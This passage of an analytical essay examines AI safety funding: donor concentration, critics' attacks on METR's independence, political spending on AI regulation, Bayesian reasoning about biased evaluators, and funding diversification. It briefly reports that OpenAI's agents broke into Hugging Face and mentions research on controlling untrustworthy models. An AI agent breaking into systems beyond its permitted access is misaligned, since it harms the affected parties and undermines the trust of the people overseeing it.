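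Critics also attacked METR, which had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just left to join METR. METR replied that it takes no money from the leading AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. These personal ties would exist even if METR were funded entirely with public money.

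In a post on X, Bass (2026) claimed that METR was on Anthropic's "payroll". He reasoned that Good Ventures owned more than $7 billion of Anthropic shares and paid for most of the field, so METR needed Anthropic to succeed. The $7 billion figure is unsupported, and Moskovitz gave METR nothing through Coefficient Giving. Bass's argument would have been stronger had he cited Tallinn, who invested in Anthropic and funds METR. But METR has other donors, and a donor's investment in Anthropic does not let Anthropic decide whether METR can pay its staff.

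The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) describes evaluators, donors and the journalism programmes they subsidise as a "reinforcing system". This is partly true, since philanthropists pay for some reporting on AI risk and investors in AI companies support groups that assess those companies. Such a system could grow without anyone coordinating it, because each group gains when the others make AI look more dangerous, and it could still mislead the public.

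The same article criticizes METR for working with RAND, which gets more than half of its money from the federal government. Critics already object to evaluators taking money from companies and wealthy donors, so if government money is also objectionable, evaluators have almost no acceptable funders.

Two other critics allege deliberate planning. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, describes a premeditated effort through political committees, philanthropies and non-profits to win support for a government-imposed slowdown. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argues that Coxon's resignation was part of an organised media strategy, although he thinks Coxon's fears are sincere. Goertzel's main factual point is that Coxon belonged to the effective altruist network before he worked at OpenAI or Anthropic.

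The man's earlier membership is consistent with a planned campaign, but also with him being worried and having friends who shared his post because they were worried too. Messages agreeing on the timing, or a grant made for the purpose, would show that the campaign was planned. A map of who funds whom is not enough to show this, because people who share a belief often share funders.

The personal ties between Anthropic and the patrons' advisers are much better documented. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, writes that Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, married Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later helped lead Open Philanthropy. Their 2017 wedding website described both as excited about effective altruism, but in 2025 she told Wired that she did not identify with the term. Shultz finds this hard to believe, and playing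 down ties that are so easy to look up invites criticism.

### The other side's money

Attacks on AI safety's donors also have wealthy backers. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), an analysis published by Model Republic, used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts that criticised the field. It sorted the tweets into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or criticising METR, and found that each rose sharply after Coxon resigned. Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or political groups that oppose AI regulation.

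Johnston also found heavy posting by commentators with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who think safety fears are company hype. His evidence that the industry orchestrated the backlash has the same weakness as the evidence against Coxon. Critics acting independently would also have posted more after a famous resignation. And because he chose accounts that took part in the attacks, his sample cannot be used to estimate the share of all criticism that came from the industry. He accepts that well-funded safety groups also deserve scepticism.

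The money is easier to trace in elections. The table lists four of the largest groups. Most are networks that include super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums.

| Group | Position | Money | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future and affiliates | Lighter regulation | More than $140 million raised | April 2026 |
| Innovation Council Action | Against stricter regulation | At least $100 million planned | March 2026 |
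| Public First Action | Stronger safeguards | $80 million raised | June 2026 |
| Guardrails Alliance | Stronger safeguards | $11.7 million raised | October 2026 |

The first total comes from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) names OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among Leading the Future's main backers. ABC News (2026) reports that Innovation Council Action has ties to two of President Trump's advisers. Public First Action's total, from Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), includes $20 million from Anthropic, which gave more later. If Innovation Council Action raises what it plans to spend, the two groups that oppose stricter rules will have had about $240 million, compared with $92 million for the other two.

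The two sides were closer in spending. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reports that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on candidates by mid-October. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the Leading the Future and Public First networks together spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a New York candidate who supported AI safety laws. Public First is on the safety side, so the two totals probably overlap, and subtracting one from the other would not give the industry's spending. Leading the Future also left much of its money unspent. The two biggest groups had raised more than $200 million but spent only about $44 million on candidates by the end of June, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026).

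Good Ventures is a private foundation, so it cannot legally pay for election campaigns. The safety side's political money comes from a wider group of people, though many have ties to AI companies. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and belongs to New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he began giving after seeing what Leading the Future was doing. He did not want politicians to stay silent for fear of a rich opponent. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) reports that OpenAI staff gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups that backed him, although Brockman wanted Bores to lose. Brockman later cancelled a second $25 million gift to Leading the Future, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI.

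The claim that a few donors are buying AI policy therefore does not describe these elections well. A sceptic has better reason to worry about Anthropic, which funds Public First Action, a group that campaigns for rules on Anthropic's own industry. Anthropic barred the group from spending the money on elections, but the gift frees up the group's other money for them.

### Would the public worry anyway?

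Sacks's charge implies that Americans would worry much less about AI if a few donors had not paid people to frighten them. That claim is least convincing for the complaints that have influenced voters most. Sledge attributes the AI industry's retreat from contested races to anger over data centres and the threat to jobs. People living near a proposed data centre can work out without a research institute's help that it may be noisy or raise their electricity bills.

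Donors have spent much more on the risk of human extinction than on other harms from AI, but warning people about extinction seems to be a poor way to recruit campaigners. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised study of 3,467 British adults who read about different harms from AI. Reading about extinction made them the least willing to act, with a score of 14 out of 100. The article also notes that PauseAI's largest protest drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures. Signing a petition takes less effort than attending a protest, so the comparison exaggerates the gap.

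People can believe in a danger without campaigning about it. In a Politico poll that Forlini cites, 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Donors may have contributed more to this belief than to anger over data centres, because they have paid for research, books and journalism on human extinction for a decade. But Americans have also seen films about murderous machines and heard warnings from the heads of AI companies. A single poll cannot separate these influences. Comparing countries where the donors have spent a lot with countries where they have spent almost nothing would be more informative.

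Coxon's resignation was the obvious trigger for the increase in September 2026. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research which suggested that AI then became more prominent in the public's mind in one week than it had over the previous year. Coxon's salary had come from AI companies. Safety groups may have helped to spread his message, but a grant cannot normally get a message 170 million views.

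The attacks on donors do not seem to have reduced public hostility to AI. Forlini reports that hostility appeared to grow after the administration's campaign began, but the campaign coincided with so much alarming news that its effect cannot be isolated.

People can worry about AI without trusting the groups that warn about it. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) found that American adults viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, but that these views were less politically divided. Its data end in 2025, before the administration targeted effective altruism.

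An evaluator also needs credibility with government and the AI industry. According to Curi, some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the leading companies, and other firms would like to do the evaluations. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients. It has fewer links to effective altruism, but it depends on clients' fees, which METR refuses to do.

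### What a biased warning is worth

An evaluator's funding gives a reason to doubt its warnings, but it does not make the warnings false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much the doubt should matter. Suppose an evaluator warns of 90% of real dangers and 20% of false ones, and a reader starts with a 50% belief that a model is dangerous. After a warning, the reader's belief should be:

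(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 82%

If bias makes the evaluator warn in 60% of the cases where there is no danger, the same warning raises the reader's belief that the danger is real to only 60%. The table also includes a lenient evaluator, which misses half of the real dangers but rarely gives a false alarm.

| Evaluator | Warns of real dangers | Warns of false dangers | Belief after a warning | Belief after no warning |
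|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |
| Alarmist | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Lenient | 50% | 10% | 83% | 36% |

Leniency takes little away from a warning, so readers should take notice if an evaluator known for going easy on a company says its model is dangerous. A finding that nothing is wrong is less reassuring, because the chance that the model is dangerous is still 36%, more than three times what it would be after the same finding from an unbiased evaluator.

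Barrios and colleagues use a slightly different model, in which a biased researcher reports a finding in some fixed share of the cases where an unbiased one would have reported nothing. If that share is half, false alarms again rise from 20% to 60%, but the evaluator also catches 95% of real dangers instead of 90%. A warning then raises the reader's belief to 61%. A finding of no danger still lowers it to 11%, as it would if the evaluator were unbiased. Someone who thinks safety groups are alarmist in this way should therefore discount their warnings but not their reassurances.

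Suspicion of an evaluator can weaken its warnings even when the suspicion is wrong. If a reader thinks there is a one-in-four chance that an honest evaluator is alarmist, its warning raises the reader's belief to 75% instead of 82%. An accusation like Bass's can therefore reduce an evaluator's influence without anyone showing that the evaluator made a mistake.

#### Evidence that others can check

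An evaluator can recover some of this credibility by publishing its tests so that others can repeat them. Suppose that the alarmist evaluator gives a warning and an unbiased second team, whose mistakes are unrelated to the first team's, confirms it. The reader's belief should then be:

(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 87%

This is higher than the 82% from a single unbiased evaluator whose work nobody has checked. But if the second team shares the first team's bias, perhaps because the same funder chose both, the figure is only 69%. A second opinion is much more useful when it comes from a group with a different funder.

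Medical research supports the idea that strict methods limit a funder's influence. Barrios and colleagues combined published reviews and found that industry-funded studies were 1.4 times as likely as others to report significant results that benefited the sponsor. In observational studies, where researchers have more freedom in choosing whom to compare, the odds were 22 times higher. In randomised trials the difference was much smaller. There seems to be no comparable analysis of AI safety research.

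Another team with access to a model can test a claim that the model can break into a particular computer system, much as researchers can repeat a randomised trial. A forecast that AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction depends far more on judgement, so the forecaster's funding and beliefs matter more. Some investigations fall in between. Outsiders could check the reasoning in METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face break-in, but they would need OpenAI's records to repeat the work.

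Repeating a test also cannot correct a funder's choice of what to study. If donors pay for a hundred tests of whether models deceive users and none of whether models discriminate against job applicants, all hundred results could be accurate and still give a lopsided account of the dangers.

#### Which way the bias runs

Critics disagree about how the money affects AI safety work. Some say that donors who believe in an AI catastrophe pay people to raise alarm, while others say that evaluators with links to Anthropic will go easy on it. Bass combines these charges, arguing that frightening people about AI advertises Anthropic's models and leads to rules that favour it. This is possible, but some warnings would lower the value of Anthropic's shares.

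A donor who fears AI but owns shares in AI companies has reasons to welcome both alarming reports and lenient ones. A reader who knows only that such a donor paid for a report cannot tell whether it is more likely to be too alarming or too lenient.

An evaluator's record would be a better guide to whether it is biased. If its warnings about OpenAI's models proved false more often than its warnings about Anthropic's, or if it missed more of the dangers in Anthropic's models, that would suggest a bias towards Anthropic. A high rate of false alarms about every company would suggest that it was simply alarmist.

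## Attempts to reduce dependence

Hardly anyone would pay for AI safety work before 2015, so without a few large donors it would often have had no funding. A rich patron can back an unpopular idea without persuading a committee or the public, decide quickly, and absorb failures that would ruin a smaller foundation. A dominant funder can also plan for a whole field, for example by training researchers a few years before its other grantees need to hire them. The grants that Coefficient Giving counts as successes support some of these claims better than others.

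### Early bets

Berger's letter for 2025 uses MATS as its main example from AI safety. The programme, which began with a $250,000 grant from Coefficient Giving, now admits 4–7% of applicants and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. That is a good record, but people selected this carefully might have found safety jobs anyway. A comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place would better show what MATS adds. Berger also discloses that his wife joined the MATS staff in December 2025.

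The first MATS grant is better evidence for the value of early funding than for the value of concentrating funding among a few wealthy donors. Many donors can afford $250,000, and MATS needed only one who was willing to risk it on a few students. A donor's wealth matters more later, when it can pay for a programme to grow from five fellows to a hundred.

Coefficient Giving also cites Redwood Research, whose work on controlling untrustworthy models has since spread to the UK AI Security Institute. Adoption by a government is a fairly demanding test, but the funder chose these examples itself and left out the $30 million it gave OpenAI in 2017, 120 times the first MATS grant. A funder that tolerates failure should have some failures to report, and a full list of its early grants would show what share succeeded.

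Coefficient Giving's record on technical research is mixed evidence that a dominant funder can act quickly and strategically. In September 2023 it had one grantmaker working mainly on technical AI safety, according to *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (Skoglund and Jona, 2023), and its AI teams could not evaluate every plausible grant. Because it provides so much of the field's funding, a staff shortage there can delay much of the field's work. Coefficient Giving later admitted that it had been slow to see that better AI models were making technical safety research more worthwhile, and was glad that the Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been funding some. Once it changed its mind, it quickly simplified its approval process and raised its technical safety grants from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

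### Coefficient Giving's call for more funders

In October 2025 Coefficient Giving published its own argument for bringing in other donors. It gave four reasons:

- Good Ventures turns down some excellent opportunities, which may include conservative groups working on AI policy.
- Policy groups benefit from donors who share their politics or region, and many of the best grantees want less than half of their money from any one source.
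- Other funders can correct Coefficient Giving's blind spots.
- The field is still too small. Climate philanthropy came to about $9–15 billion in 2023, which Coefficient Giving estimates was 20 times what AI safety received in 2024.

Coefficient Giving's comparison with climate funding implies that AI safety received $450–750 million in 2024. That looks too high beside Manifund's figure of $566 million for 2025, so the gap between the two fields was probably wider than Coefficient Giving thought. But the size of the gap is little evidence of how good the unfunded projects are.

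Because of these four factors, Coefficient Giving believes it can typically offer outside donors grants that are "2-5x as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding". It published no calculation or list of grants to support this. "Marginal" funding refers to the least promising grants that Good Ventures still makes. Good Ventures' average grant should be more cost-effective than those too, so the claim does not mean that outside donors' money does two to five times as much good as Good Ventures' money in general.

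Matching could explain part of the multiple. If a group will take no more than half its money from Good Ventures, each outside dollar lets it accept another dollar from Good Ventures, which would otherwise have gone to a marginal grant. Suppose the group does v times as much good per dollar as that marginal grant. The outside dollar then produces a net gain of:

v + v − 1 = 2v − 1

With matching, a group 1.5 to 3 times as good as the marginal grant would therefore give the full range of two to five times. The group itself would have to be two to five times as good if there were no matching.

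Todd's 2024 estimate that excluded groups faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher can be used as a rough check on Coefficient Giving's claim. Good Ventures would not match gifts to those groups, so his figures support a multiple of 1.5 to 3, which overlaps only with the lower part of Coefficient Giving's range. The multiple should also shrink as new donors fill the best gaps. Coefficient Giving was recruiting donors when it made the claim, but it was also in effect admitting that its main donor was missing good grants.

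Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, would rather have a second funder of Coefficient Giving's size than see Coefficient Giving double. He judges concentration by whether anyone else could become a grantee's majority funder if the main one left. He also recalls strategy meetings in which organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. This is direct testimony that grantees try to anticipate their funder's views, though he doesn't say whether any of them dropped an idea as a result. Lewars runs an advisory firm for donors and manages a fund, and he tells readers to discount his argument accordingly.

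### New donors or new deciders

More funders can mean more ultimate donors, more people making decisions, or only more intermediaries. The table compares the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Example | Adds ultimate donors? | Adds people who decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | Astralis Foundation | Yes, more than a dozen | One more team |
| Evaluator platform | Lightcone Commons | A few so far | Yes, 15 evaluators |
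| Regranting | Manifund | Sometimes | Yes |
| Government-led fund | Alignment Project | Yes, including AI companies | Yes |
| Reserves and multi-year grants | CFG | No | No |
| Membership dues | Sierra Club | Yes | Yes, if members vote |
| Refusing AI company money | METR | No, it rules some out | No |

Astralis pools money from donors in several countries, and Manifund reports that no single donor dominates. If twelve donors gave equal amounts, the fund would lose about 8% of its income when one left. Pooling protects grantees if a donor withdraws, but they still have to satisfy one team and could lose funding if it changed its strategy. Astralis also does not take unsolicited requests.

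Lightcone Commons mainly increases the number of people who decide which projects get funded. Each evaluator ranks projects by where the next dollar would do the most good. Donors then rank the evaluators they trust, and can also rank projects directly. When several donors want to fund the same project, software divides the cost among them. For example, if one donor would fund a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets, and the second donor pays the remaining $50,000. According to *Lightcone Commons*, a donor who knows none of the evaluators should allow about 10 hours to choose among them, compared with about 50 hours to choose projects on their own.

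Evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct, so someone who directs $3 million earns $60,000. This rewards them for winning donors' trust, which they can do even when their judgments are wrong.

When the platform launched in July 2026, its donors had tentatively offered about $24 million, including $15 million from Tallinn and Moskovitz. The expected total has since grown to about $45 million, but the site no longer lists most donors' amounts, so outsiders can't tell how much of the growth came from new donors. Tallinn made his $10 million conditional on another $10 million from others, which gave the organisers a reason to seek other donors.

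On Manifund, donors can fund a project themselves or give money to a regrantor, who chooses projects independently, sometimes within days. Manifund distributed $7.05 million to about 167 projects in the first ten months of 2026, an average of $42,000 each. A grant of that size can cover a researcher's salary for a few months, but it could not replace a grant like Epoch AI's.

New intermediaries often appear without much new money. Skoglund and Jona counted five new grantmaking bodies in 2023, most of them concerned with AI or the long-term future, but could not tell how much of the bodies' money was additional. One was Lightspeed Grants, which distributed Tallinn's money.

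The Long-Term Future Fund tried to become more independent that same year. Open Philanthropy stopped giving to it directly and instead offered to match other donors' gifts, up to $3.5 million. The fund gave away $5–6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. Its outgoing managers partly blamed friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy-related work, so the loss of direct support may not have been decisive. An earlier defence of the fund, *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, had warned that proposed alternatives "often die quickly".

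#### The Alignment Project

Government-led funds can bring in donors that safety non-profits rarely have. The UK AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, a £27 million fund for research on making AI systems behave as intended. The fund is supporting about 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Its backers include public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, and also Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, so a group that refuses AI company money might have to refuse these grants too.

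Some of the decision-makers are also new, but the advisory board includes Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research, which relies on funding from Coefficient Giving.

The Alignment Project's grant conditions are much stricter than those of most philanthropic funders. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that the funders normally pay monthly in arrears, once the grantee has reported on its milestones. A group with a £600,000 grant for a year's work would have to spend about £50,000 before it received anything. Grantees cannot usually negotiate the terms or spend the money on lobbying, and they must let the project use their inventions for free. The funders decide case by case whether to restrict publication, which could make some findings less credible to outsiders.

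Public funding can evidently be as hard for applicants to plan around as private donations. The UK AI Security Institute planned to notify successful applicants in November 2025. The government announced the first grants on 20 February 2026, more than five months after the deadline for initial applications, and promised a second round that summer. The institute now tells applicants in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely.

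Some foundations with no connection to the field's main donors are also funding work on AI. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* describes a coalition that wants technologists, researchers and advocates to have more say over AI, and companies to have less. The coalition would bring in new donors, but only for safety groups whose work fits those aims.

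### Five funders, two donors

Suppose a research group receives $2 million from five funders. BlueDot's grant comes from money it received from Coefficient Giving, and the Manifund regrantor is spending Tallinn's money. Moskovitz and Tallinn each pay half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant, and Tallinn pays two-thirds of the Lightcone Commons grant.

| Funder | Grant | From Moskovitz and Tuna | From Tallinn |
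|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | – |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $400,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Lightcone Commons | $300,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| BlueDot Impact | $200,000 | $200,000 | – |
| Manifund regrantor | $100,000 | – | $100,000 |
| Total | $2,000,000 | $1,500,000 | $500,000 |

Counting the five funders separately gives a concentration index of 0.33, equivalent to about three equal-sized funders. Counting the two ultimate donors instead gives 0.63, equivalent to 1.6 equal-sized funders. The group's director might expect it to lose at most half its income, but it would lose three-quarters if Moskovitz and Tuna stopped giving.

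Having five funders still gives the group some protection. If a staff member at Coefficient Giving came to dislike the group's research, the other four funders could continue to support it, and half its income would be safe. The arrangement protects the group much less against a donor leaving than against an adviser's poor judgement.

FAR.AI's five named supporters are more varied, but one of them, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also receives money from Coefficient Giving. FAR.AI expects its mix of funders to help it "weather funding environment changes". That seems reasonable, but it depends on how much each funder gives.

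### Reserves, dues and refusals

An organisation can also prepare for a donor's departure without finding another donor. According to CFG's *Our funding*, seed donors cover the European think tank's baseline costs for its first five years. A commitment like this gives donors fewer chances to threaten non-renewal, though the organisation still has to replace the money when the commitment ends.

A cash reserve lasts longer when a group's income comes from more sources. If a group has saved a year's spending and loses a donor who supplied a share s of its income, it can continue without cuts for 12/s months. That is 24 months if the donor supplied half, but only 12.5 months if the donor supplied 96%, which is Coefficient Giving's share of Epoch AI's listed gifts. A group that saves 10% of its annual spending each year needs ten years to build such a reserve. Project grants rarely allow saving,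 so the money has to come from general support or earned income.

Membership dues would bring in money from many more people, but few safety groups could cover their budgets this way. Coefficient Giving's latest renewal for Epoch AI is $68 million over three years, or nearly $23 million a year. Epoch would need about 750,000 members paying $30 a year to replace that. The Sierra Club had about half a million members in the late 1990s. A campaign group with a small budget has a better chance of supporting itself on dues, especially if its members can see the harm it is fighting.

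Refusing AI company money addresses a conflict of interest, as does Coefficient Giving's policy of donating its AI equity to a malaria charity, but refusing this money does not reduce dependence on the remaining donors. Which gifts a group refuses matters more now that AI company staff hold so much new wealth. METR turns down gifts from employees of the leading companies. According to Encode's *Donate*, the advocacy group refuses only their executives' money and has taken gifts from ordinary staff at all of them. Encode also lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters, so its policy does not exclude money from Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round.

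### What more funders cost

Each extra funder takes up staff time. Coefficient Giving estimates that its own application takes 20 hours. If every application took that long, a group would spend 20 hours raising $5 million from one donor, but 500 hours, or about three months of one person's work, raising it in grants of $200,000, even if every application succeeded.

Evaluators also run short of time. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says that he and the other evaluators for the Survival and Flourishing Fund had over 200 applications to review in 2026. The fund expected them to spend 30 hours, or about nine minutes per application, and he spent considerably more. Lightcone Commons lets evaluators ignore subjects they don't know, which saves time but may leave an unusual application unread.

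Lewars accepts that new funders would poach experienced staff from existing ones, make worse grants at first, and sometimes pay for the same thing twice. He is most concerned about the unilateralist's curse. When several funders can each act alone, a harmful project needs support from only the most optimistic of them.

The same arithmetic helps good projects that most funders dislike. Suppose each funder has a 5% chance of mistakenly approving a harmful project, a 60% chance of approving a good project with wide appeal, and a 10% chance of approving a good but unpopular one. If they decide independently, the chances that each project gets funded are:

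| Who must approve | Harmful | Good and popular | Good but unpopular |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only funder | 5% | 60% | 10% |
| Any one of five | 23% | 99% | 41% |
| Any two of five | 2% | 91% | 8% |
| Any one of fifteen | 54% | Almost 100% | 79% |

Requiring two approvals almost removes the curse, but it makes an unpopular idea slightly less likely to get money than it would be with a single funder. On these figures, early AI safety, which was unpopular, would have been four times as likely to get money with five independent funders as with one, provided each was rich enough to fund it alone. This weakens the argument that unpopular work needs a dominant patron. But if the five funders all hire from the same community, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the results will be closer to those for a single funder.

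Lewars expects there to be fewer than fifteen large funders, and argues that they could consult each other before backing anything risky. He points out that a lone funder has no peer to talk it out of a mistake. Lightcone Commons encourages that kind of discussion, but it relies on persuasion alone to stop a harmful grant.

### Do varied incomes help non-profits survive?

Research on other non-profits gives only modest support for diversification. Hung and Hager's 2019 meta-analysis combined 40 studies and found that organisations with more varied income were in slightly better financial health. Carroll and Stater used American tax records in a 2009 study and found that such organisations' income also fluctuated less. Neither result shows that diversification prevents organisations from closing, and financially healthy organisations may find it easier to attract new sources of income.

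To grow, a non-profit may need to concentrate on one type of funder. In 2007 Foster and Fine studied 144 American non-profits founded since 1970 that had reached $50 million in annual revenue, and found that most had raised the bulk of their money from a single type of source. They looked only at successes, so their study can't show how many organisations failed while relying on one type of funder. But it fits Choi's finding that a uniform policy of diversification often does harm.

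Most of this research measures types of income, such as gifts, fees and government grants, rather than the number of donors. A charity with a thousand independent donors can therefore count as less diversified than one with a single patron and a government contract. The research group whose five funders get their money from two donors would count the same as a group with five unrelated patrons, because both get all their income from gifts.
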